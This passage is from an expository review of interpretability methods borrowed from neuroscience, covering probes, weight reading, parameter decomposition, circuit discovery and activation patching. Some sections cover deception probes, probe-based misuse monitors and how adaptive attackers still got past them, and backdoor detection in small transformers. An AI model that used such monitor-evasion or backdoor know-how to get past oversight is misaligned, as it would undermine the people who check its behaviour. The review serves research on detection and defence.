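Validation on familiar data would not have revealed the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B both scored perfectly with allies. On the same rounds with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The only difference was that Jayabahu had trained the first on the prompt wording being tested and the second on a different wording.

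Probes for deception show how much the choice of test data matters. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had perfect ranking scores on data like their training data, but the best score on two new collections combined was 0.722. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the first collection, and none scored above 0.706 on the second. In the training data and the first collection, honest and deceptive examples contained the same answers and differed only in the instructions before them. In the second collection, the deception was in the answer itself. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize an instruction to deceive. The failure is not inevitable, since a probe that another group trained on a larger model, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.964 on the second collection.

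### Probes as monitors

A company that wants to stop people from using its model for cyberattacks needs an activation pattern that keeps predicting harmful requests, but it doesn't need to know why the pattern goes with them. Sharkey and colleagues, who otherwise recommend probes only for generating hypotheses, accept that correlation alone may be enough if it also holds in the data the probe will be used on.

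Probes are attractive for monitoring because they read activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes detected harmful cybersecurity requests about as well as a language model that read the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini.

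Kramár and colleagues first had to redesign the probes, because those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The simplest design averages the scores of all tokens. If a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens that each score 5, and the rest score −1, the average is −0.994, almost the same as without the passage. Taking the highest score instead gives 5. Their new designs are more elaborate versions of this highest-score method.

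Combining a probe with a language model gave the best results. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, even though the language model checked only about 8 percent of the prompts. The margins of error were wide, however, and none of this greatly reduced the success of attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to get past the monitor.

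Later in 2026, a probe outperformed a language model that monitored text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network with about 350,000 weights to read the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, at every token. They set both monitors to flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The probe then caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, and the text monitor caught 72.7 percent. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe slowed output by 0.6 percent, though it needed an extra processor.

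Part of the improvement may come from the labels. Earlier researchers often gave a whole conversation one label, so a harmful request and the refusal that followed it both counted as harmful. Alfano and colleagues labelled each passage separately, so the probe could learn to distinguish the two. They also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But attackers in a recording can't adapt to a new monitor, so the replay is weaker evidence than a live test would be.

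At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the probe would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million harmless conversations. The rate should be lower on everyday conversations, which are easier to judge than the ones Alfano and colleagues used to set the threshold. Even so, a company with millions of users has good reason to have a second system check what the probe flags.

### Explanation, monitoring and comparison

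He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers should adopt neuroscientists' methods and match each to the question it can answer. They would use decoding to study how a system represents information, and functional localization to find which parts perform a given function. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't make either method good evidence of what a network uses to produce its output.

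To explain behaviour, AI researchers should stop inferring how a network works from a successful probe, because they can test directly whether the network uses the information. Probes are still a low-effort way to choose where to intervene. They also show what someone could learn from the activations, which matters to a company that plans to share them. To find the units behind an ability, researchers should replace localizers with estimates of each unit's effect and confirm those estimates by patching.

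Monitoring easily passes the full-access test, since a monitor needs to read the model's activations. Developers should keep probes for this purpose, but evaluate them on data unlike the training examples. The test data should separate properties that occurred together in training, such as a harmful topic and a harmful request, and should include attempts to fool the probe.

Researchers who compare systems should keep representational similarity analysis, but repeat the comparison with more than one measure of difference and more than one set of inputs. Localizers are also useful here, because a person and a model can read the same sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language-selective units in models predicted activity in people's language areas better than random sets of the same size. This result supports using the localizer to compare models with brains, even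 if those units turn out to be a poor guide to how the model produces language.

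## Inferring connections from activity, and reading the weights

Neuroscientists also use recordings to estimate which parts of a brain influence one another. They usually can't read the connections in a living brain, so they measure how closely the activity of two areas or neurons rises and falls together. They call this measure functional connectivity. AI researchers can read every connection in the model's weight file, so functional connectivity looks like the clearest case of a borrowed method they should drop.

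### What correlated activity leaves out

The activity of two neurons can be correlated even when they aren't connected. Suppose neuron A sends the same signal to B and C, and each adds independent noise with the same variance as the signal. B and C then have a correlation of 0.5, although neither affects the other. A researcher who has recorded A can subtract its influence, but one who hasn't may conclude that B and C are connected.

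Correlation can also miss a real connection. If A excites B directly and inhibits it just as strongly through C, B's activity doesn't change with A's. Cutting either route would reveal the other. Granger causality also uses the order of events, but it did no better than correlation on the computer chip.

Correlations also reveal relations only among neurons that happen to be active during the recording, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. Their experiment avoided this problem by activating the neurons directly. It also tested how well a complete wiring map predicts the responses.

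### What a wiring map predicts

Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, but they still find its activity hard to predict. Randi and colleagues stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms and found a reliable response in 1,310 pairs of neurons, or 6 percent of those they measured. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show a response, but many of them passed an equally strict test for having no response.

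The researchers then built a simulation from the map, setting the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and estimating its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from the genes each neuron uses. They compared simulated and real responses using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average response for every pair. The simulation scored below 0. Agreement improved but was still poor when they instead fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding connections that were absent from the map.

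Chemical signalling that bypasses the synapses explains part of the disagreement. In 18 mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the map predicted responses somewhat better. Such signals can reverse the expected effect of a connection. One sensory neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner through a synapse but excites it overall, because it also releases neuropeptides. Some of the disagreement comes from the simulation's simplified neurons and from variation in the real responses between trials and between worms, rather than from the map.

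A map of part of the fruit fly's brain has been more useful. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections copied from the fly. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers, two for each neuron type and one for the strength of each kind of connection. Without using any recordings of neurons, they then trained the network to detect motion in video, a task this part of the fly's brain is known to perform.

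They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light increasing or decreasing, and the networks' typical prediction was right for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the two best-known families of motion detectors. These results required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the networks still predicted the response to light increasing or decreasing well, but not the preferred direction of motion. Networks predicted activity poorly when they were trained on the task with only a coarse map of which cell types connect.

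The fly result is compatible with the worm result because the fly researchers predicted what each type of cell prefers, which is easier than predicting the size of every response between pairs of neurons. They also knew what the circuit was for. Seung (2024) didn't have that advantage in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, which used fly wiring to predict that six little-studied cell types detect the orientation of shapes. Those predictions are hypotheses for experimenters to test. A wiring diagram generally allows many patterns of activity, but *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that recordings from a few neurons can show which pattern is right.

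### What weights add to a map

Anyone who simulates a brain from its connectome has to get the sign and strength of each connection from elsewhere, and Kyllmann and Keesey warn that errors in guessing the sign carry over into the simulated activity. An AI model's weights give both the sign and the strength, and no signals travel outside the listed connections. A researcher who also knows the network's design can therefore calculate its exact activity for any input.

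But calculating the activity means running the model, and researchers who talk of reading the weights usually hope to understand the model without running it. Attention is one obstacle, because an attention layer recalculates how much one token draws on another for each text, so the model's file contains no fixed weight between the two.

Another obstacle is that models pack more features into a vector than it has positions. For example, a vector with two positions can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these unit-length directions is −0.5. A later unit that reads the first feature with a weight of 1 therefore also reads each of the other two with a weight of −0.5, even if those connections serve no function.

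Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such useless or harmful connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others, about 331 million connections. In "ACETYLCHOLIN", for example, the last token is "IN" and the right continuation is "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever that connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

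In another case, the strongest positive connections to a feature that detects new lines came from positions in the text, but a second set of connections, through the attention layer, almost exactly cancelled them. Taken alone, the first set suggested that the feature depends on position.

Some large weights are informative. For example, the strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect. To separate informative connections from misleading ones, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each connection changed the model's predictions on about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 0.01, from about 3.3. That still left roughly 100 million connections to interpret, even though the model was very small. The estimate also depends on activity,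 so the researchers had to run the model to find out which weights were worth reading.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find more meaningful units than single weights. The researcher splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each part measures how far the input x extends along one direction, v, and multiplies another vector, u, by that amount. If v is (1, 0), u is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 5), the part measures 3 and outputs (0, 6). A matrix can be split into such parts in endless ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them.

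*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts that the model needs only occasionally. A second network estimates how much each part matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then weaken or remove the parts that don't matter and check that the model's predictions stay the same. Training adjusts the parts and the estimates together, with penalties for needing many parts at once and for needing any part too often.

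Removing any combination of unneeded parts must leave the predictions intact. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the method, which tried combinations at random. The 2026 version, VPD, also searches for the combinations that damage the predictions most.

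The researchers used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which had any effect, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many parts had recognizable functions, and some in the attention layers spanned several heads. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts words about emotions.

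The parts don't reproduce the model perfectly. With all of them included, the rebuilt model performed as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. That figure fell to 27 percent when unneeded parts were weakened at random, and to about 8 to 12 percent when only the needed parts were left. Damaging combinations found by a longer search made the predictions collapse. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they acknowledge that theirs is not at all robust to the longer searches. A commenter in an online discussion of their paper, *Interpreting language model parameters*, adds that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are all active on every token.

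*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each part of a matrix to a feature in the model's activations. Its method, ASPD, trains the parts together with something like a sparse autoencoder, and each part switches on only when its feature is active. The parts must also reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas in VPD the criterion is the final output of the whole model.

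The researchers tested both methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four pieces of text that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. With ASPD's parts, the language model succeeded 68 percent of the time for GPT-2 Small, 62 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 57 percent for Qwen-3-8B. With VPD's parts, it succeeded 37, 20 and 22 percent of the time, respectively.

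Cao and colleagues then removed the ASPD parts with the strongest effect on a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B. This was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, while the same experiment with VPD was no more selective than removing random parts. Even with ASPD, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5 percent of the change in other features.

The comparison may be unfair to VPD, which its inventors had used on all of a model's matrices together. ASPD also drops the requirement that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. ASPD's parts are therefore easier to describe, but there is less reason to think they are the model's real mechanisms. Because ASPD gets its features from activations, it depends on activity data even more explicitly than VPD does.

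### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have weights that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each task, removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

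One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. One unit detects an opening mark, another is positive for one kind of mark and negative for the other, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. The main components of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in a text of 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in a text of 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in the shorter text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly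 predicting what a model does on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding a circuit than drawing a diagram of it.

The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiments and presents evidence that the small circuits don't match what the whole model does.

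Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

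recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss)/(loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000, and it rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. A good rule had to recover at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere *except* where the rule applied had to recover no more than 0.25, and the rule could cover at most half of the text. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text. These are the shares of nonzero feed-forward weights with a rule that reliably passed:

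| Model | Weights explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0 percent |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6 percent |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5 percent |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4 percent |

Even in the best model, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. A rule also describes when a weight matters rather than what it does. The method explained almost nothing in dense models, and nearly all the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

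Researchers have started to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to choose a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

### Language models that read weights

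In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read the weights of tiny transformers, which had about 2,000 each. They first taught it to calculate a tiny transformer's output. It couldn't do the whole calculation in one pass. In a test on the feed-forward layer, it was right only 45 percent of the time, about as often as it could have been by ignoring that layer's weights. When the researchers split the work into five passes and left the simpler steps to ordinary code, accuracy on new transformers reached 99 percent.

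They then trained a version to answer questions about defects, such as whether a network has units that are never active, and used it to look for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. None of the training examples had a backdoor. The reader's ranking score was 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds, including some designed to be hard to spot.

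In the four-way test, the best simple statistical detector did slightly better than the trained reader on standard backdoors, but it fell below chance on the faintest ones, where the reader scored 0.77. At the setting that caught 94 percent of standard backdoors, the reader also wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues say that simply giving such a reader all of a network's weights becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

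General-purpose language models may be able to read weights without special training. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could work out which game a small network had learned to play by examining the network's weights. GPT-6 Astra also edited 0.016 percent of a small language model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

Ahmed (2026) examined the part of this claim about reading weights in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, every weight of image networks with about 125,000 weights, but no tools and no way to run the networks. Claude did some impressive arithmetic and correctly inferred, for example, that one network had stopped training after about three updates.

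Claude was much worse at interpreting the numbers. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, as the training data for two networks, but gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but every class it named was wrong, apparently because it had relied on the dataset's usual class order.

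These were mostly single trials, and Ahmed doesn't claim to refute Takehi and colleagues. They used a different model and let it run code in several experiments. But the result shows that a correct description of a famous kind of network is weak evidence that the reader understood its weights. Changing the order of the outputs is a good control because it leaves the calculation intact but makes remembered labels useless.

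### Regression when the weights are available

In 2026 some AI researchers went back to inferring connections from activity, although they had the weights. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, did this because testing connections by intervention takes too much computing when a model has tens of thousands of features in each layer. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs and then predicts each later component, y, from the earlier ones, x₁, x₂ and so on. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

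Σ(y − a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ − …)² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes every nonzero coefficient. Suppose the earlier components are unrelated to one another, and the researcher scales each so that its squared values add up to 1. If ordinary regression gives coefficients of 0.8 and 0.05, a λ of 0.2 reduces the first to 0.7 and the second to zero. The components whose coefficients remain nonzero form the proposed circuit. The order of the model's calculations determines the direction of each link, so CircuitLasso avoids one of the neuroscientist's problems.

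Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks with small transformers whose true circuits they knew. It made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, counting missed and false links, and took 16 seconds. The best competing method, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, made 2.98 errors and took 49 seconds. The speedup was larger with sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find features that influence a prediction about someone's profession, and an intervention-based method took 908. After the researchers removed the features related to gender and retrained the final classifier, the two methods gave similar accuracy.

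CircuitLasso also made the mistakes expected of a method based on correlations. In GPT-2 Small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. More sentences of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in the false link. The paper cautions against treating the coefficients as exact causal effects.

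Saving computation can justify a method that neuroscientists first adopted for lack of access, because computing still takes time even with full access. But researchers should check how much the method saves. Regression compares every pair of locations in the model, so going from 10 locations to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, and the gradient method may then be faster.

Interventions can also take less computing time than they seem to. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible links, but a researcher who changes one earlier feature can measure its effect on all 10,000 later ones in the same run. At one second per run, testing every link on one input would take less than three hours. Testing many inputs and layers might still take too long, and regression would then be a reasonable way to choose which links to test.

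An AI researcher can check the links that the regression selected by intervening on them, which a neuroscientist with only recordings cannot do. But about four-fifths of CircuitLasso's errors on the 17 tasks were missed links, which checking the selected links would not reveal. Researchers should therefore also test a random sample of the links that the regression rejected.

### Inferred wiring and activity data

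AI researchers should stop using correlations to find out which connections exist, because they can read the connections exactly from the weights. They still need to know which connections matter on a particular kind of input, and they can't determine this from the weights alone. For this, they should replace functional connectivity with measures that combine a connection's weight with the activity that passes through it, and confirm the important cases by intervention. Regression on activations is worth keeping as a quick way to decide what to test.

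Weights generally can't replace activity data. Parameter decomposition and the rules for single weights both depend on running text through the model. The main exceptions so far are narrow, such as interpreting context-independent features with WeightLens and partly predicting how strongly counterweights respond.

Reading the weights is most useful when nobody knows which inputs to try. A backdoor doesn't show up in recorded activity unless the inputs include its trigger, but its connections are still in the weights file. Those connections have little effect on ordinary text, so a researcher who discards every weight with little effect there may discard them along with the useless ones. Anyone searching for hidden behaviour should keep the inactive connections and look for inputs that would activate them.

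## Limits that remain with full access

A researcher who can read every weight and make any change still has to choose which changes to test, because even a small model allows too many to try them all. Full access does not remove this difficulty or several others, so it is not a reason to drop methods that help with them, though those methods may have other faults.

### Too many combinations

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher can remove them one at a time in 144 runs per prompt. But because of self-repair, some heads look important only when others are missing too, so finding them requires removing heads in combination. There are 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a billion for 30 components and about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144.

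Having many possible sets of heads doesn't by itself make the right one hard to find. Navigation software finds the shortest route across a country without trying every route. But *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for many questions about circuits, no algorithm can find the answer efficiently on every network, unless a conjecture that most computer scientists believe (P ≠ NP) is false.

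They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are made of layers like a transformer's feed-forward layers. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit of at most 50 units that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, because the researcher only has to run it. But the general problem of finding a circuit within a given size limit is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through all the inputs.

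Adolfi and colleagues got similar results for finding small sets of units that change the output when ablated or patched. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, or the algorithm only has to succeed most of the time. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already presented related proofs about understanding cognitive systems through their circuits, and concluded that the hardness remains "even if all these and many other obstacles are removed".

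These proofs are about the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but they write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Researchers can translate some of the hard problems into a standard form that existing software often solves well.

Researchers can also settle for a circuit that works but isn't necessarily the smallest. Suppose a researcher numbers a network's units from 1 to 1,000. Keeping all of them reproduces the output, and keeping none does not. The researcher tests the first 500, then the first 250 if those work or the first 750 if they don't, and keeps halving the range. After about ten tests, this finds a number k for which the first k units work and the first k − 1 fail. The first k units are then a working circuit that can't do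 without unit k, although it may include hundreds of useless units. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automatic methods are suited to this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find are often too large and fail on new inputs.

Selective units are also easy to find, because the researcher only has to check which units activate above a threshold for one set of inputs and below it for another. This may be one reason why selective units have stayed popular despite being a poor guide to importance. Researchers can also test every combination of components in a small group. The three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small and their eight known backups have 2,048 subsets, so a researcher who already suspects these heads can test them all.

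### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually judge a circuit by comparing it with the whole network on sample inputs, but the circuit may fail on inputs they didn't try. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification software, which can prove that something holds for every input in a region, such as every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. They gave the same input to the network and to a copy in which only the circuit was active, and had the software check that the two outputs never differed by more than a set amount.

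They did this for networks that recognize handwritten digits, animals and vehicles, or traffic signs, and for one that processes pictures of runways. For comparison, they also found circuits in the usual way, by sampling, and checked how many of those matched the network throughout the region:

| Pictures | Average size, by sampling | Matched throughout | Average size, with proof | Time with proof |
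|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 units | 19.2 percent | 15.8 units | 10 minutes |
| Animals and vehicles | 16.5 feature maps | 46.5 percent | 19.2 feature maps | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 feature maps | 27.6 percent | 29.6 feature maps | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 5.8 feature maps | 9.5 percent | 6.8 feature maps | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, so most of the sampled ones seem to have lacked a few important components.

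Hadad and colleagues also proved that some circuits match the network whatever realistic values the remaining components take. Circuits they found by setting those components to zero or their averages passed this stricter test only 33 to 63 percent of the time.

A third kind of proof sets a minimum size for working circuits. If removing components A and B together always breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one of them. If removing C alone also breaks it, every working circuit needs at least two components. The researchers collected many such sets to calculate a minimum size, and some of their circuits were exactly that size. The argument requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit, which they proved for certain combinations of their guarantees.

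All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle the most advanced models. The proofs also cover only small regions around chosen pictures.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that works on larger networks, including GPT-2 Small. A circuit often changes when someone replaces a few of the examples used to find it. Anani and colleagues therefore delete examples at random, find a circuit from those that remain, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits. If p is the chance of deleting each example, the component's place in the circuit is safe against

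r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p

changes to the examples, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so nobody could alter the result by adding, removing or replacing up to five examples. Because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of repetitions, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

In one image network, this procedure kept a unit for teeth in the circuit for African crocodiles and left out one for birds. Circuits for language tasks needed up to 80 percent fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. However, the guarantee doesn't protect against a mistake that the underlying method makes on nearly every selection of examples, so the certified circuit will contain that mistake.

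### Patches that create the effect they find

When there are too many parts to test, researchers can train an algorithm to find the right one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in a layer such that patching along it changes the answer as intended. If a and b are the layer's activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

b′ = b + (a · v − b · v)v

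Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can go wrong, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0. Only the third passes the input on.

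Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although neither of these units carries the signal in a normal run. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, where that difference has no effect, and writes part of it into the second, which is normally inactive.

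Patching along the opposite combination (the first unit minus the second) changes the output by −4. Patching the third unit changes it by +4, as does patching along the misleading direction. The three effects add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole layer. In normal use, the effects of the two combinations of the first and second units cancel, but patching only one combination prevents this.

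Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched a layer of 3,072 feed-forward units, which contributes little to the task, for a direction that represents which name came first. Patching the direction they found lowered the model's margin for the right name by 46.7 percent, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The next matrix reduces the 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch lowered the margin by only 13.5 percent.

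DAS also found a direction that passed this check, in the vectors sent between the model's blocks. This direction lowered the margin by 140.7 percent, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. Removing the ineffective part reduced the effect only to 127.5 percent. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend further checks on what DAS finds rather than rejecting the method.

### The dispute over these illusions

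In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several inventors of DAS reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that a good direction can fail the check. In the three-unit network, removing the ineffective part of the third unit's direction shortens that direction, and patching along what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

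That calculation leaves the direction at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the misleading direction. The check can't distinguish the two in this network at either length, because the network has only one output. This weakens the example for both sides but has little bearing on GPT-2 Small.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 Small weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They pointed out that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with this much effect would together reliably change the answer.

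The deeper disagreement is over whether one description of a network can be more correct than another. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, since redefining the units could make the misleading direction the real one. In GPT-2 Small, the same redefinition would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the vector that carries information past it. This difference matters for a researcher who claims to have found the model's normal mechanism, though it may not matter for one who only wants to control the output.

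Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which patches had relied on them. One task was to continue prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun. When the pathways were easy to detect in single units and present while DAS was searching, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on them.

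Checking whether the patched activations looked unusual did not help. On the pronoun task, the two standard distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the false successes. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning the patched model with each later unit held within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This gave ranking scores of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed single units outside their range. The method was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

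In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, no more than 0.8 percent of successful patches showed signs of a hidden pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal. Such pathways may be uncommon in ordinary experiments, although the test would miss many that work through abnormal combinations.

Because of how researchers train DAS, a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole layer does. Researchers have taken the larger effect as a sign that the direction isolates the concept especially well. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of a change's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change. In the three-unit network, they add up exactly. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the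 rest must push the output in the opposite direction by twice the effect of the whole.

Training that always rewards a larger effect selects such parts. In 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input. This removed most of the excess just before the output. They recommend patching the whole state as a reference because it involves no learning. That comparison would have exposed the false direction in GPT-2 Small, but not the one in the three-unit network, where the part and the whole have equal effects.

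Random controls are also useful because an edit can succeed in a place that has no special role in the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that researchers believed controlled a model's truthfulness. With a simple editing method, editing these heads worked much better than editing others. But with a search for the best possible edit, editing 16 randomly chosen heads worked about as well.

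A patch may also have effects that the experiment doesn't measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes changes that do nothing in one context but alter the output in another, and recommends repeating an intervention in several contexts.

### Sparse autoencoders and dimensionality reduction

Dimensionality reduction and sparse autoencoders both give researchers an alternative to studying single units. An autoencoder calculates a list of features f from the activations x, then rebuilds x from them:

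f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, E and c are learned numbers, and each d is a direction of length 1. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the first term is the error and the second penalizes active features.

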